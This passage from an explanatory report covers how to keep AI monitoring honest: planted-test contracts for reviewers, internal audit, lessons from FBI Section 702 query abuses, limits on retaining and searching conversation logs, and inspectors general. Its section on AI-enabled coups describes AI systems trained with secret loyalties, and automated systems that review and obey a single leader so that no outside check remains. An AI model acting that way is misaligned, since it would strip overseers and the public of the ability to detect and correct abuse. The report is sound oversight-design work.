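The payments can be worked out exactly. Let *q* be the probability that Ann plants a mismatch, and let counting the till cost Bob one unit of effort. Ann pays *k*/*q* for correctly reporting a planted mismatch and *k*/(1 − *q*) for correctly reporting none. If Bob counts, he expects to earn

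*q* × *k*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × *k*/(1 − *q*) − 1 = 2*k* − 1.

If he guesses, he expects to earn *k*, whichever report he makes. So counting is better for him whenever *k* is greater than 1. At *k* = 1, the value in Rahman's own example, he is indifferent.

The less often Ann plants a mismatch, the larger the reward for finding one must be. If she plants one on 1 night in 100, the reward must be at least 100 times the cost of a night's counting. An employer that never fines anyone and can pay at most 20 times that cost has to plant mismatches on at least 5% of nights.

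Organizations used similar tests long before AI monitors. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on airport baggage inspectors' screens, and police investigators who dropped wallets of marked money near randomly chosen officers to see who would hand them in.

The model depends on several assumptions that can fail in a company:

- **The principal wants the truth and keeps its promises.** Ann loses money if Bob is careless. An executive may prefer a quiet monitor before a launch, and then the plants or the rewards may stop.
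- **The plants stay secret.** Ann acts alone, but at Tamarack the tester, an engineer and perhaps the agent's user may know about a plant. Rahman acknowledges that the contract fails if the worker tells the monitor what the principal has arranged.
- **People care only about average pay, and rewards can be very large.** Few employees would accept a job in which most of their pay depended on rare events, and few companies would offer it.
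- **Only planted violations occur.** If a waiter steals from the till on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage for reporting the theft. In Rahman's model the other workers do as they are told, so this never happens. Real agents and employees do break rules.

Tamarack can solve the last problem by paying reviewers a normal salary and scoring them only on records whose correct answer it already knows, some harmful and some clean. Reviewers cannot tell which records count toward the score, so they have to read all of them, and they lose nothing by reporting a real incident. Rahman describes a similar practice on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where workers who judge image quality occasionally receive images whose quality is already known.

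Collusion is harder to solve. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, studied guardians with no ethical motives who watch one another in a chain, where any two neighbors can strike a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment. Under these assumptions, monitoring is impossible if rewards and punishments have an upper limit, as they do in any company. The real situation is less bleak because some reviewers have ethical motives, but the finding is still a reason to keep testers and reviewers in separate teams and to have somebody outside the chain look at the results.

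### Internal audit that reports to the board

Inside a company, that outsider can be the internal audit function, a team that checks whether the company's controls and risk management work. It reports to the board of directors, while the monitoring team, the log team and the testers report to executives. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that the developers of the most advanced models should each have one.

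Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. The first line makes the product and manages its risks, the second supports and challenges the first, and the third, internal audit, takes no part in operations and checks the other two. At Tamarack, the agents' owners would be in the first line, and the monitoring team would probably be in the second.

Non-executive directors work part-time and depend on managers for information, and managers may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. Internal auditors can also look for practices that are documented but not followed. For example, a safety framework may include a promise to pause if protections prove inadequate, but a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to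 find the protections adequate.

For monitors, the auditors should start from the live system. They could pick 20 exemptions that are actually in force and look for the approval of each. This can reveal exemptions that nobody approved, which a sample drawn from the approved exemptions would miss. They can also compare the sealed list of plants with the reviewers' reports, which would expose a testing team that had stopped planting.

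In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate audits of systems such as logging and monitoring as medium in cost and in how quickly the findings go out of date. Audits of governance, such as who may overrule whom, are cheaper and their findings last longer, but they can miss technical failures. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident policies but left known security flaws unpatched.

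Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, which is slow for a company whose tools change every month. Gomez and colleagues suggest adding rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after incidents, and continuous automated checks. Tamarack could automatically compare live exemptions with approvals every night. Audits also take time from the teams under review, and Schuett accepts that a serious finding could delay a model's release by weeks or months.

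The most serious objection is that internal auditors are employees of the company they audit. They formally answer to the board, but they work alongside the managers whose projects they examine and may hope to later join their teams. Schuett concedes that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and that every internal audit function constantly struggles to stay independent. He therefore wants outside auditors as well.

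To reduce this influence, Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists for particular reviews. They also favor a waiting period before anyone who has moved from a safety team can audit controls they helped design. Hiring an outside firm for every audit would look more independent, but the firm would need access to very sensitive information and might also want to sell the company other services.

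Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these links do not show how much the auditors themselves contribute. In 2023 Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit function, so there is no record of how one performs at these companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, now requires them to assess how well they manage the most serious risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets each company decide who does the assessment.

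The auditors' independence therefore depends largely on the board. If the directors appoint the head of audit, set the team's budget and must approve any dismissal, a manager who dislikes a finding has less power to punish the auditors for it. But if the chief executive in practice chooses the directors, the auditors still answer to management, and only people outside the company can provide an independent check.

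## Keeping monitoring data from being used for other purposes

Even when nobody has switched off or narrowed a monitor, people can misuse the records it collects. A public chatbot's records include what users told it about their health, debts and politics. When a business connects a coding agent to its software, the records can include much of that software's source code. Records of a company's own agents show what each employee worked on, how quickly they worked, and what they complained about.

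Many people could find other uses for monitoring data. A manager might look up a slow worker, and a sales team might want to know which customers are building a rival product. Police may want a suspect's conversations, and an intelligence service may want a foreign official's. A faction inside a company or government could search for its opponents. Some secondary uses are lawful and justified, such as handing over one account's records under a court order, so a company needs rules that distinguish these from improper uses.

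The best-documented parallel is the FBI, which for years improperly searched foreign intelligence records for information about Americans.

### How the FBI searched foreign intelligence for Americans

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' calls and messages from US communications companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies may not target Americans, but they collect whatever Americans write to the targets. The FBI receives a small part of this data, covering about 3% of targets in 2025, and its staff can search it by name, phone number or email address. They may search only for foreign intelligence, and only if specific facts suggest they will find some.

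The fullest account of how staff broke this rule is the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025). Improper searches began to rise in about 2016. Some staff were looking people up for any damaging information, without a specific reason to expect foreign intelligence. In 2020 and 2021 the people they improperly searched for included:

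- people arrested during the protests of summer 2020
- suspects in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol
- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- members of Congress.

Two features of the FBI's search software made the problem much larger. A batch tool let one person search for many names with a single justification, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. Batches accounted for tens of thousands of improper searches between 2019 and 2021. The software also included Section 702 records in every search unless the user opted out, and some staff searched them without knowing it.

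Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, which is independent of the FBI, found many of the violations by checking samples of searches. They must report every violation they find to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves the program's rules each year. In 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's practices broke the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. It noted that the FBI, unlike the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), did not make staff write down why they were searching for an American. This made the FBI's searches harder to check.

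Congress also limited police use in 2018 by requiring the FBI to get the court's permission before reading the results of certain searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI never asked, although the Justice Department reported several cases in which it should have. When the department reported that the FBI had run no crime-only searches for information about Americans in three months, the court replied that this "strains credulity."

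### The reforms and what they changed

The FBI, the Justice Department and Congress added controls almost every year from 2019. The count for 2025 comes from the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), written by the staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency that reviews how counterterrorism programs affect privacy.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans | Main changes around that time |
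|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | Staff choose a reason from a list; the FBI founds an internal audit office |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | Searches leave out Section 702 records unless the user opts in; lawyers approve batches of 100 or more; staff write reasons in their own words |
| 2022 | 119,383 | The deputy director approves searches about politicians and journalists; training becomes annual |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Repeat offenders face escalating penalties; staff give the reason before searching, not after; lawyers approve every batch |
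| 2024 | 5,518 | A new law requires approval and a Justice Department audit of every search for an American, and bans most crime-only searches |
| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI starts recording searches made through a filter tool |

Among the searches that Justice Department lawyers reviewed, the share that failed the legal standard also fell, from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022. In the year after the April 2024 law, the lawyers examined all 9,089 searches labeled as concerning Americans and found that 68 failed. Of these, 37 failed because of typing errors, 13 were broader than the approved search, and only 18 lacked enough facts to justify them.

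The reforms came too close together for anyone to measure each one separately. The new default did remove searches that nobody had intended to make, but its effect was smaller than the 93% fall in searches for Americans from the first half of 2021 to the second suggests. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board notes that a single user, working on a Russian threat to US infrastructure, had run almost all of the first half's searches in a few large batches. The evidence for approving batches is clearer. The inspector general's review counted only two searches in batches that failed the standard since lawyers began approving every batch in September 2023.

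These controls may also have stopped some useful searches. Witnesses told the inspector general that long forms, repeated questions from auditors, and fear of what some called "FISA jail" discouraged colleagues from running searches. None of the witnesses who run searches said they were reluctant themselves, and nobody has measured how many justified searches the FBI no longer makes.

The counts also omit some searches. From 2014 until early 2025, a filter in the FBI's main system let staff pick out one person's messages from a set of results. Justice Department lawyers noticed it in August 2024 and decided that each use was a new search, but the system had not recorded them. The privacy board's staff thought the harm was probably minimal, since the filter almost always showed part of what the user had already found. An AI company could easily make the same mistake by logging searches on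 its main search page but not those made through dashboards and scripts that give access to the same records.

### What has happened to the overseers and the law

The FBI's internal audit office never had enough staff. During the inspector general's review, its national security unit had six people and more than a dozen vacancies. In March 2025 the FBI told employees that the office would move into its Inspection Division and lose its own assistant director, who resigned the next month. The privacy board's staff later reported that the office's work had not changed. The inspector general could not yet judge the move's effect, and recommended that the Justice Department keep auditing every search for an American after its legal duty to do so ended in April 2026.

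Approval of the FBI's most sensitive searches depends heavily on its deputy director, because Congress gave that official the decision and barred political appointees from making it. Dan Bongino, who took the post in March 2025, had not been a career FBI employee, but the FBI classed his appointment as a career one. Searches in sensitive categories, which include politics, the media and religion, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI suggested operational need and greater familiarity with the rules as likely reasons, but had not studied the question. It keeps no record of the requests a deputy director refuses, so outsiders can't tell whether the approval is a real check. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General recommended that the FBI start recording refusals, but the FBI rejected the recommendation.

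President Trump also removed the privacy board's three Democratic members in January 2025, days after dismissing inspectors general at many agencies. That left one member, too few to vote on a report. In the board's 2023 report, a majority argued for court approval of searches for information about Americans, and two members dissented. The 2026 report, which found that the reforms seemed to be working, contains only the staff's analysis.

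Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. Before the deadline, CBS News' *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) reported that an uproar over Bill Pulte, the acting director of national intelligence, could doom a vote to extend it. Collection continues because the court approved a one-year certification in March. According to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection can run until March 17, 2027. Supporters want to renew the law through the annual defense bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) describes this plan as a way to act before a new Congress that would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil society groups oppose the plan and want to require warrants for searches for Americans. As of mid-November, Congress had not settled the matter.

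### Deliberate misuse at the NSA

The Justice Department attributed many of the FBI's violations to misunderstanding, but people have misused the NSA's surveillance systems intentionally. In September 2013 the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, sent Senator Charles Grassley a list of 12 confirmed cases since 2003. In many of them, the person had looked up a partner or former partner.

The cases show how much detection depends on routine review. On his first day with access, one man searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend, and an audit found the searches four days later. Another employee listened to foreign women's phone calls over about five years. The NSA found out only after a woman he was seeing told another government employee that she suspected him. Several people on the list resigned or retired before the agency could discipline them.

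Twelve cases in a decade is few for such a large agency, but the list includes only misuse that somebody discovered or confessed. Congress's audit agency, GAO (2026), found a similar weakness in another area of the FBI's work, its preliminary inquiries known as assessments. The FBI relies on staff to report their own violations of the rules for assessments, and has acknowledged that this probably misses some.

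### Safeguards for an AI company's records

Tamarack's legal department could search the monitor's records for leakers because no rule forbade it. The company should begin by writing down what the records are for, such as detecting misuse of its models, investigating incidents and testing the monitor. It should also list forbidden uses, including judging employees' performance, finding people who talk to reporters, and studying customers' products. General wording is easy to stretch to cover other uses. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the purpose of its newest retention rule as "our safety work," and an executive could call a hunt for a leaker safety work too. Anthropic made a narrower promise in June 2026 not to use the data to train new models or for anything unrelated to safety, as quoted in lebovic's forum thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention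 for Fable and Mythos*.

Next, Tamarack should require a reason for every search. Before any results appear, the reviewer enters the incident number and explains in a sentence why the search should help. The FBI's experience supports requiring a written explanation and requiring it before the results appear. The court doubted that choosing from a list of reasons achieved much, and when the FBI asked for reasons only after a search, some staff found ways to read the results without giving one. Anthropic's rule covers part of this step. By default, none of its staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can gain access, for example when an automated system flags something, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter.

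Such a log deters misuse only if somebody reads it. A reviewer from another department should check every search that names an employee, journalist, politician or critic of the company, and a random sample of the rest. The most sensitive searches need full review because a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including a single improper search, although it has a 64% chance of including at least one if the same person makes 20.

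Every record also needs a deletion date. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Investigators need the flagged conversations, but these can pile up for years if nobody has to justify keeping them. Tamarack should give each flagged record an owner and a new deletion date, and should also delete the copies in investigators' own files. Anthropic's list of the models covered by the rule describes 30 days as a minimum, so a customer who wants to limit misuse of the records still needs a maximum retention period.

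Managers, lawyers and personnel staff should have no access to monitoring records. If a reviewer investigating a flag finds an employee copying secret model files, the reviewer should pass the case to a designated officer outside the monitoring team, who decides whether it falls within the written purpose. The officer should not search the employee's older records for lesser faults. This rule will sometimes protect someone who has done wrong, but without it employees have good reason to avoid monitored tools.

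Most safety teams can answer questions about trends without seeing individuals' data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which Anthropic's models summarize conversations, leave out private details, and group similar conversations, so that analysts see only groups above a minimum size. Comparing reports can still expose someone. If one report covers 50 employees and the next covers the same group without one person who has left, subtracting the second from the first reveals that person's activity. This analysis also can't replace an investigation of a particular attacker, which requires finding the attacker's account.

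### Referring users to the police

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to a national clearinghouse. Anthropic made 15,079 child-safety reports to it in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Other disclosures to the authorities depend on company policy. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI (2025) wrote that human reviewers could refer a user to the police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. The company was not referring self-harm cases at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

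A strict threshold for reporting users to the police can leave a dangerous person unreported, while a loose one can send armed officers to the home of somebody writing a crime novel. Monitors and reviewers make mistakes. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. People who appeal are not a random sample, so the error rate for all bans may be quite different from the 11% of appeals that succeeded. A mistaken police referral can do far more damage than a mistaken ban, and the company cannot undo it.

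Tamarack should therefore have two trained people apply a written threshold, send the police only the messages that bear on the threat, and review every referral afterwards. It should handle requests from the police separately. It should demand the order the law requires, except in emergencies, and publish how many requests it received and how many it refused.

### How long to keep conversations

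There is a strong case for keeping conversations, because offline monitors need them to detect attacks spread over many requests. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose Tamarack's monitor needs five related requests to recognize a campaign, and an attacker sends one every four days. If Tamarack kept conversations for 7 days, it would have only one or two of the requests at a time, compared with seven or eight if it kept them for 30 days.

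Older records also help a company investigate its own mistakes. Anthropic could review its contractor gap only because it still had eleven months of transcripts. If it had deleted the transcripts after 30 days, it could have examined only the last month.

The risk grows steadily the longer conversations are kept. If Tamarack handles a million conversations a day, a thief or dishonest employee could search 30 million in a 30-day store and 365 million in a one-year store. Each extra month adds the same exposure but less benefit once the store covers most campaigns. This favors keeping ordinary conversations for a fairly short period and flagged cases for longer. The log of staff searches should be kept for years, since it is the evidence of any misuse by the company's own staff.

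Business customers who had paid for no retention objected to Anthropic's data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that the company had relented, although Anthropic still applies the requirement to organizations unless it has told them they are eligible for an exception. CX Today advised buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers logs, metadata and safety signals.

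OpenAI is testing another approach, a system that looks for misuse across related requests and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without keeping the customer's data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). If this works, OpenAI's staff will have no conversations to misuse, but they and any outside overseer will also have less evidence to check whether a signal was right. Planted tests could partly make up for this.

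### Monitors and the seizure of power

Most of these safeguards assume that the people at the top want them to work. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines what could happen if they don't. A leader who wants to seize power illegally has always needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and some attempts have failed because they refused. If AI systems could do those people's work, a small group that controlled the systems would no longer need their cooperation.

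Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could be used for a coup. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Someone could train a secret loyalty into AI systems that other people then rely on, including in the military. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for planning, hacking or weapons development. They recommend that AI developers and governments adopt rules against using AI for coups, check models for hidden loyalties, and share access to powerful capabilities among several parties.

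The leader of such an attempt would want an exemption from monitoring, since the records might be the only evidence of what a largely automated workforce had been told to do. The leader would also want to search the records, which could show who was likely to object. Justice Department lawyers caught the FBI's violations because they worked outside the FBI and could read its records. That check would disappear if AI systems both made and reviewed the searches and all obeyed the same leader.

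The argument has several weak points. It depends on AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and on governments giving such systems real power. Rival companies and countries with similar models could resist a group that tried to take over. Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning and the history of ordinary coups, and any estimate of its probability is a guess. As for the remedies, giving more parties access to powerful systems could help terrorists or hostile states, and recording everything leaders do with AI would create another store of sensitive data.

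The objection about capability is less convincing because a company would have to set up controls on its leaders before they had the means to resist them. Competition offers some protection, but less if one company pulls far ahead or a government takes control of several. The FBI and NSA cases already justify most of Tamarack's safeguards, regardless of how likely a coup is. The argument about coups adds that the monitor must cover the chief executive's own use of AI and that someone the chief executive cannot dismiss must hold the logs, which those cases alone might not suggest.

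## Making an overseer independent: the record of US inspectors general

An overseer whose job, budget and access to records depend on the operator will find it hard to report that the operator has broken its promises. Since 1978, Congress has tried to protect inspectors general from this pressure by law. Each inspector general works inside a federal agency, audits and investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. There were 70 inspectors general as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general on a single day, which tested most of their legal protections at once.

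### How the office works

The inspector general model grew out of a failure of internal audit. In the 1970s congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in its audit and investigative units. A House committee recommended putting those units under one official who ran no programs and reported directly to the secretary. Congress created that post in 1976, and the Inspector General Act of 1978 set up 12 similar posts. A Senate committee explained that auditors have an inherent conflict of interest when they work for the person whose programs they audit. Tamarack's monitoring team has the same conflict because it reports to the head of research.

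Congress has substantially amended the act four times.

| Year | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1988 | More inspectors general; separate budget accounts for those at the largest agencies; outside reviews of their work |
| 2008 | A council of inspectors general, with a committee to investigate its own members; advance notice to Congress before a removal; independent lawyers |
| 2016 | Wider access to agency records |
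| 2022 | Fuller reasons for a removal; limits on who may fill a vacancy |

Presidents appoint half of today's inspectors general, with the Senate's consent, mostly at Cabinet departments and other large agencies. The heads of smaller bodies appoint the other half. The law requires both to ignore political affiliation and to choose people for their integrity and their ability in fields such as accounting, law and investigation. All but two inspectors general serve without a fixed term.

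An inspector general can open an audit or investigation without the agency head's permission, and the head can't stop one except in some national security cases. Inspectors general have direct access to the agency's records, and they can subpoena documents, question people under oath, and hire their own staff. They can also examine a problem broadly or narrowly. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, the inspector general audited waiting times across a region, inspected care at one medical facility, and investigated employees accused of manipulating waiting times at another. Tamarack's overseer would likewise need to be able to examine anything from all the company's exemptions to the conduct of one manager.

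An agency has little chance to delay or rewrite an inspector general's finished report. Twice a year, each inspector general sends a report to the agency head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but can't change the text. If an inspector general reports a particularly serious problem, the head must send that report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general also post finished audits on their own websites within three days of giving them to the agency head.

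The budget rules work similarly. Each inspector in the executive branch writes a separate estimate. The agency head and the president can ask Congress for less, but the president's budget must also include the inspector's original figure and any warning from the inspector that the lower amount would seriously hinder the work. Inspectors at the largest agencies also have their own account in the budget law, which makes it hard for the agency to spend their money elsewhere. Those at smaller agencies usually share the agency's account.

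Protection against dismissal is weaker. The president can dismiss the inspectors general whom presidents appoint, and agency heads can dismiss the ones they appoint, usually for any reason. In most cases they must give both houses of Congress 30 days' written notice. Congress tightened this rule in 2022 because Trump had dismissed two inspectors general in 2020 after losing confidence in them, according to The Washington Times (2025). The notice must now give "the substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons," as quoted by Law & Crime. A few inspectors general have more protection. The Postal Service's inspector general can be removed only if at least seven of its nine governors and three members of its regulatory commission agree in writing that there is cause, such as neglect of duty.

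The 2022 amendments also stop a president from quickly putting a political ally in charge of a vacant office. An assistant named in advance takes over automatically. The president can choose someone else only after another 30 days' notice to Congress, and only from people who have recently worked in an inspector general's office.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. They included all but two of those at the Cabinet agencies, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities." Agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings. Nobody had given Congress the 30 days' notice or reasons for the individual dismissals.

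Eight of the 17 sued for back pay and an order letting them return to work, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Storch v. Hegseth*. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that Trump had obviously broken the Inspector General Act, but she refused to reinstate them. If she had reinstated them, he could have sent Congress the required letter and lawfully dismissed them again 30 days later. Such an order requires plaintiffs to show irreparable harm, and Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reported her view that losing 30 days of work did not qualify.

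Reyes postponed the rest of the case, including the question of whether the notice rule is constitutional, until the Supreme Court had decided a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026, after that decision, she told both sides to prepare their requests for a final ruling without a trial. By then the eight inspectors general had been out of office for almost 18 months, and the court had awarded them nothing.

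The rule failed Hurwicz's test, because breaking it was more attractive than following it. Trump could lawfully have dismissed the same people by giving reasons and waiting a month. Ignoring the rule let him remove them sooner and without explaining each decision, and the resulting lawsuit had done the White House little harm. Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, told Government Executive (2025) that the judge's recognition of the violation still mattered and that he hoped it would lead to better protections.

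The limits on temporary replacements did not affect permanent ones. From March to May 2025, Trump nominated new inspectors general at four of the eight plaintiffs' agencies. NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* reported that his choices across the government included former political appointees from the agencies they now oversee, a co-author of the conservative policy plan Project 2025, and a Republican congressman. Eleven current and former staff members said the new inspectors general had promoted the president and his appointees in ways that contradicted their legal independence. Outsiders now have less reason to trust a favorable report from these offices, although staff in a dispute with new managers are not neutral witnesses and a former political appointee may still be a demanding inspector.

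Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* blames Congress for much of Trump's success in bringing the inspectors general under his control, but it also argues that his control is incomplete. In early 2026, for example, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security was still able to write to congressional committees to warn them about the department, according to Pasternak's *Undoing Accountability*.

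### Withheld money and missing reports

In 2025 the White House budget office refused to release money that Congress had appropriated for the inspectors' council. POGO's *Don’t Put Independent Watchdog Office Under White House Control*, a letter from an advocacy group, reports that the office relented only after members of both parties objected. The budget rules covered how inspectors request money and how Congress grants it, but they did not stop an official from withholding it afterwards.

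The inspectors' own offices have also become smaller. Government Executive's *Inspectors General* reported that the average Cabinet inspector general's office had shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit. It also reported that inspectors were producing fewer oversight reports. The drop in reports could come from staff losses, a change in priorities or pressure not to publish, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which. One acting inspector general called the period the best time to be in the profession because of its focus on fraud.

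A cancelled review is especially hard for outsiders to detect. The agency head usually can't stop a review, but a new inspector general can drop a predecessor's unfinished work. The duty to publish within three days covers only finished reports, so the public may see that the number of reports has fallen without learning which subjects were dropped. Tamarack's overseer could prevent this by publishing the title of every review when it begins and explaining why any review ended without a report. If publishing a title would warn the person under investigation, the overseer could give it to the board in confidence.

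### Who investigates the inspectors

In 2008, Congress created the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. Its Integrity Committee handles complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff, except for criminal matters, which go to the Justice Department. Most of the committee's members are inspectors general, and the FBI and the Office of Government Ethics each have one representative on it.

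GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) found serious weaknesses in this arrangement. Between October 2020 and March 2025, the committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Pursuing so few complaints may be reasonable, since many are irrelevant or lack evidence, but a single program manager screened out about 97% of all complaints. The committee's standards required a lawyer to check every complaint the manager considered frivolous, but the chair dropped this check in January 2021 and nobody changed the written standards.

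Anthropic's automated filter, which discards most of its monitor's flags, has the same weakness, because nobody knows what it has missed unless somebody examines at least a sample of what it rejected. If a second reader checks 300 randomly chosen rejections and finds no mistakes, the error rate is very probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would give a sample with no mistakes only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). For the committee, even a 1% error rate would have meant about 160 wrongly rejected complaints, more than ten times the number of investigations it completed.

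The committee was also slow. From a random sample of 79 cases, GAO estimated that only 24% met all the deadlines for opening and review. GAO also examined five completed investigations. The law limits investigations to 150 days, but the shortest of the five took 427 days and the longest 1,246. GAO chose the five for variety, so they may not be typical of the other ten.

The committee has no investigators of its own and borrows them from inspectors' offices, which have other priorities. In the five investigations, 37 of the 90 monthly progress reports were missing, and officials said they couldn't force the offices to send them. The files contained no evidence that anyone had checked whether the borrowed investigators were independent of the people they were investigating. The committee expected peer reviews, in which one inspector's office examines another's work, to catch poor investigations,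 but no office had ever told it that a peer review had included one of these investigations.

In four of the five cases, the committee and the investigators reached different conclusions, and the final reports did not fully explain why. In one, investigators concluded that an official had not been candid with them. Four years had passed since the events, which made the evidence harder to interpret. The committee attributed the official's answers to the passage of time and found the allegation unproven.

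Even a clear finding of misconduct may have no effect, because the committee can only recommend action to whoever appointed the inspector. In 2024 a panel of inspectors found that the Homeland Security inspector general had abused his authority and committed substantial misconduct, and recommended considering his removal. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Trump Administration’s Undercutting of Oversight Hurts Taxpayers and Beneficiaries* notes that Trump could have dismissed him for cause. Trump kept him in office but dismissed 17 other inspectors general.

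GAO also described how the inspectors general of the Defense and Agriculture departments handle similar complaints differently from the council. Both have specially trained investigators for cases involving senior officials, and more than one person reviews each complaint. The council accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, which include restoring the second check on rejected complaints and explaining any disagreement with the investigators.

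Some House Republicans want to go further with H.R. 9725, which would abolish the council and its Integrity Committee and move some of their work to the White House budget office, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to H.R. 9725* (2026). Supporters of the bill cite GAO's findings. Fifteen former inspectors general opposed the bill in July 2026 in POGO's *Former IGs to Congress* because it would put control of oversight in the president's executive office. GAO's evidence supports speeding up investigations and improving records, but not giving the work to the budget office, which withheld the council's money in 2025.

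### What the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter*

On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not require a president to have cause to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, and that the commission uses that power when it writes binding rules, decides cases and sues in federal court, so the president must be able to dismiss its members at will. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected members of independent agencies. In a separate case the same day, the Court upheld the protection of Federal Reserve governors because of the central bank's distinct history.

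The case did not concern inspectors general, and most of them had no such protection. It is still uncertain whether Congress can make a president wait 30 days and give reasons before removing an inspector general. Lawyers for the inspectors could argue that inspectors write no rules and decide no cases, and that a short delay leaves the choice with the president. The government could answer that inspectors subpoena documents, investigate private contractors and, in some offices, make arrests. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that some offices carry no executive power, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

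Stronger protections, such as those for the Postal Service's inspector general, now look more doubtful. The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint, which could affect 30 inspectors general.

Their staff may be safer from dismissal. In July 2025 the Justice Department dismissed a federal prosecutor, Maurene Comey, in an email citing the president's constitutional powers. *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026) examined the law that protects her and millions of other federal employees, which allows removal only for reasons that promote "the efficiency of the service," after notice and a chance to reply. The judge rejected the administration's argument that this law takes power from the president (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). If higher courts agree, a president could replace an inspector general but would still need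 such a reason to dismiss the office's experienced auditors.

### Presidential control or protected tenure

Inspectors general are unelected, but they can subpoena records, damage careers and slow down policies that voters chose. If the president can't dismiss an inspector who abuses these powers, no elected person is responsible for the abuse. Roberts argued in *Slaughter* that officials in general answer to the president, and the president to the people, only if the president can remove them (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*). Smith (2026), who supports the decision, stresses in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this power belongs to any president, whatever the party. GAO's findings strengthen the case for letting presidents remove inspectors. A new president who had to wait for the Integrity Committee could spend most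 of a term with an unfit inspector in office. Even if the president could remove inspectors, Congress would still have GAO, its own hearings and its control of spending.

Defenders of protected tenure can reply that elections hold a president to account only if voters know what the government has done. Inspectors general supply some of that knowledge, often by examining the president's own appointees. If the president can dismiss them without cause, inspectors have to weigh unwelcome findings against the risk of losing their jobs, and some may soften their reports even if no one threatens them. Requiring cause would still let a president remove an inspector for incompetence or misconduct. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, adds that the Constitution has no specific provision on removing such officials, and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887.

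The two arguments conflict over who should have the final say, but both support requiring a president to give reasons for removing an inspector general. The emails of January 2025 gave voters no reasons they could judge, so they did not serve accountability to the public either. Protected tenure is harder to defend when nobody can quickly investigate a bad inspector, so the case for it depends partly on a working Integrity Committee.

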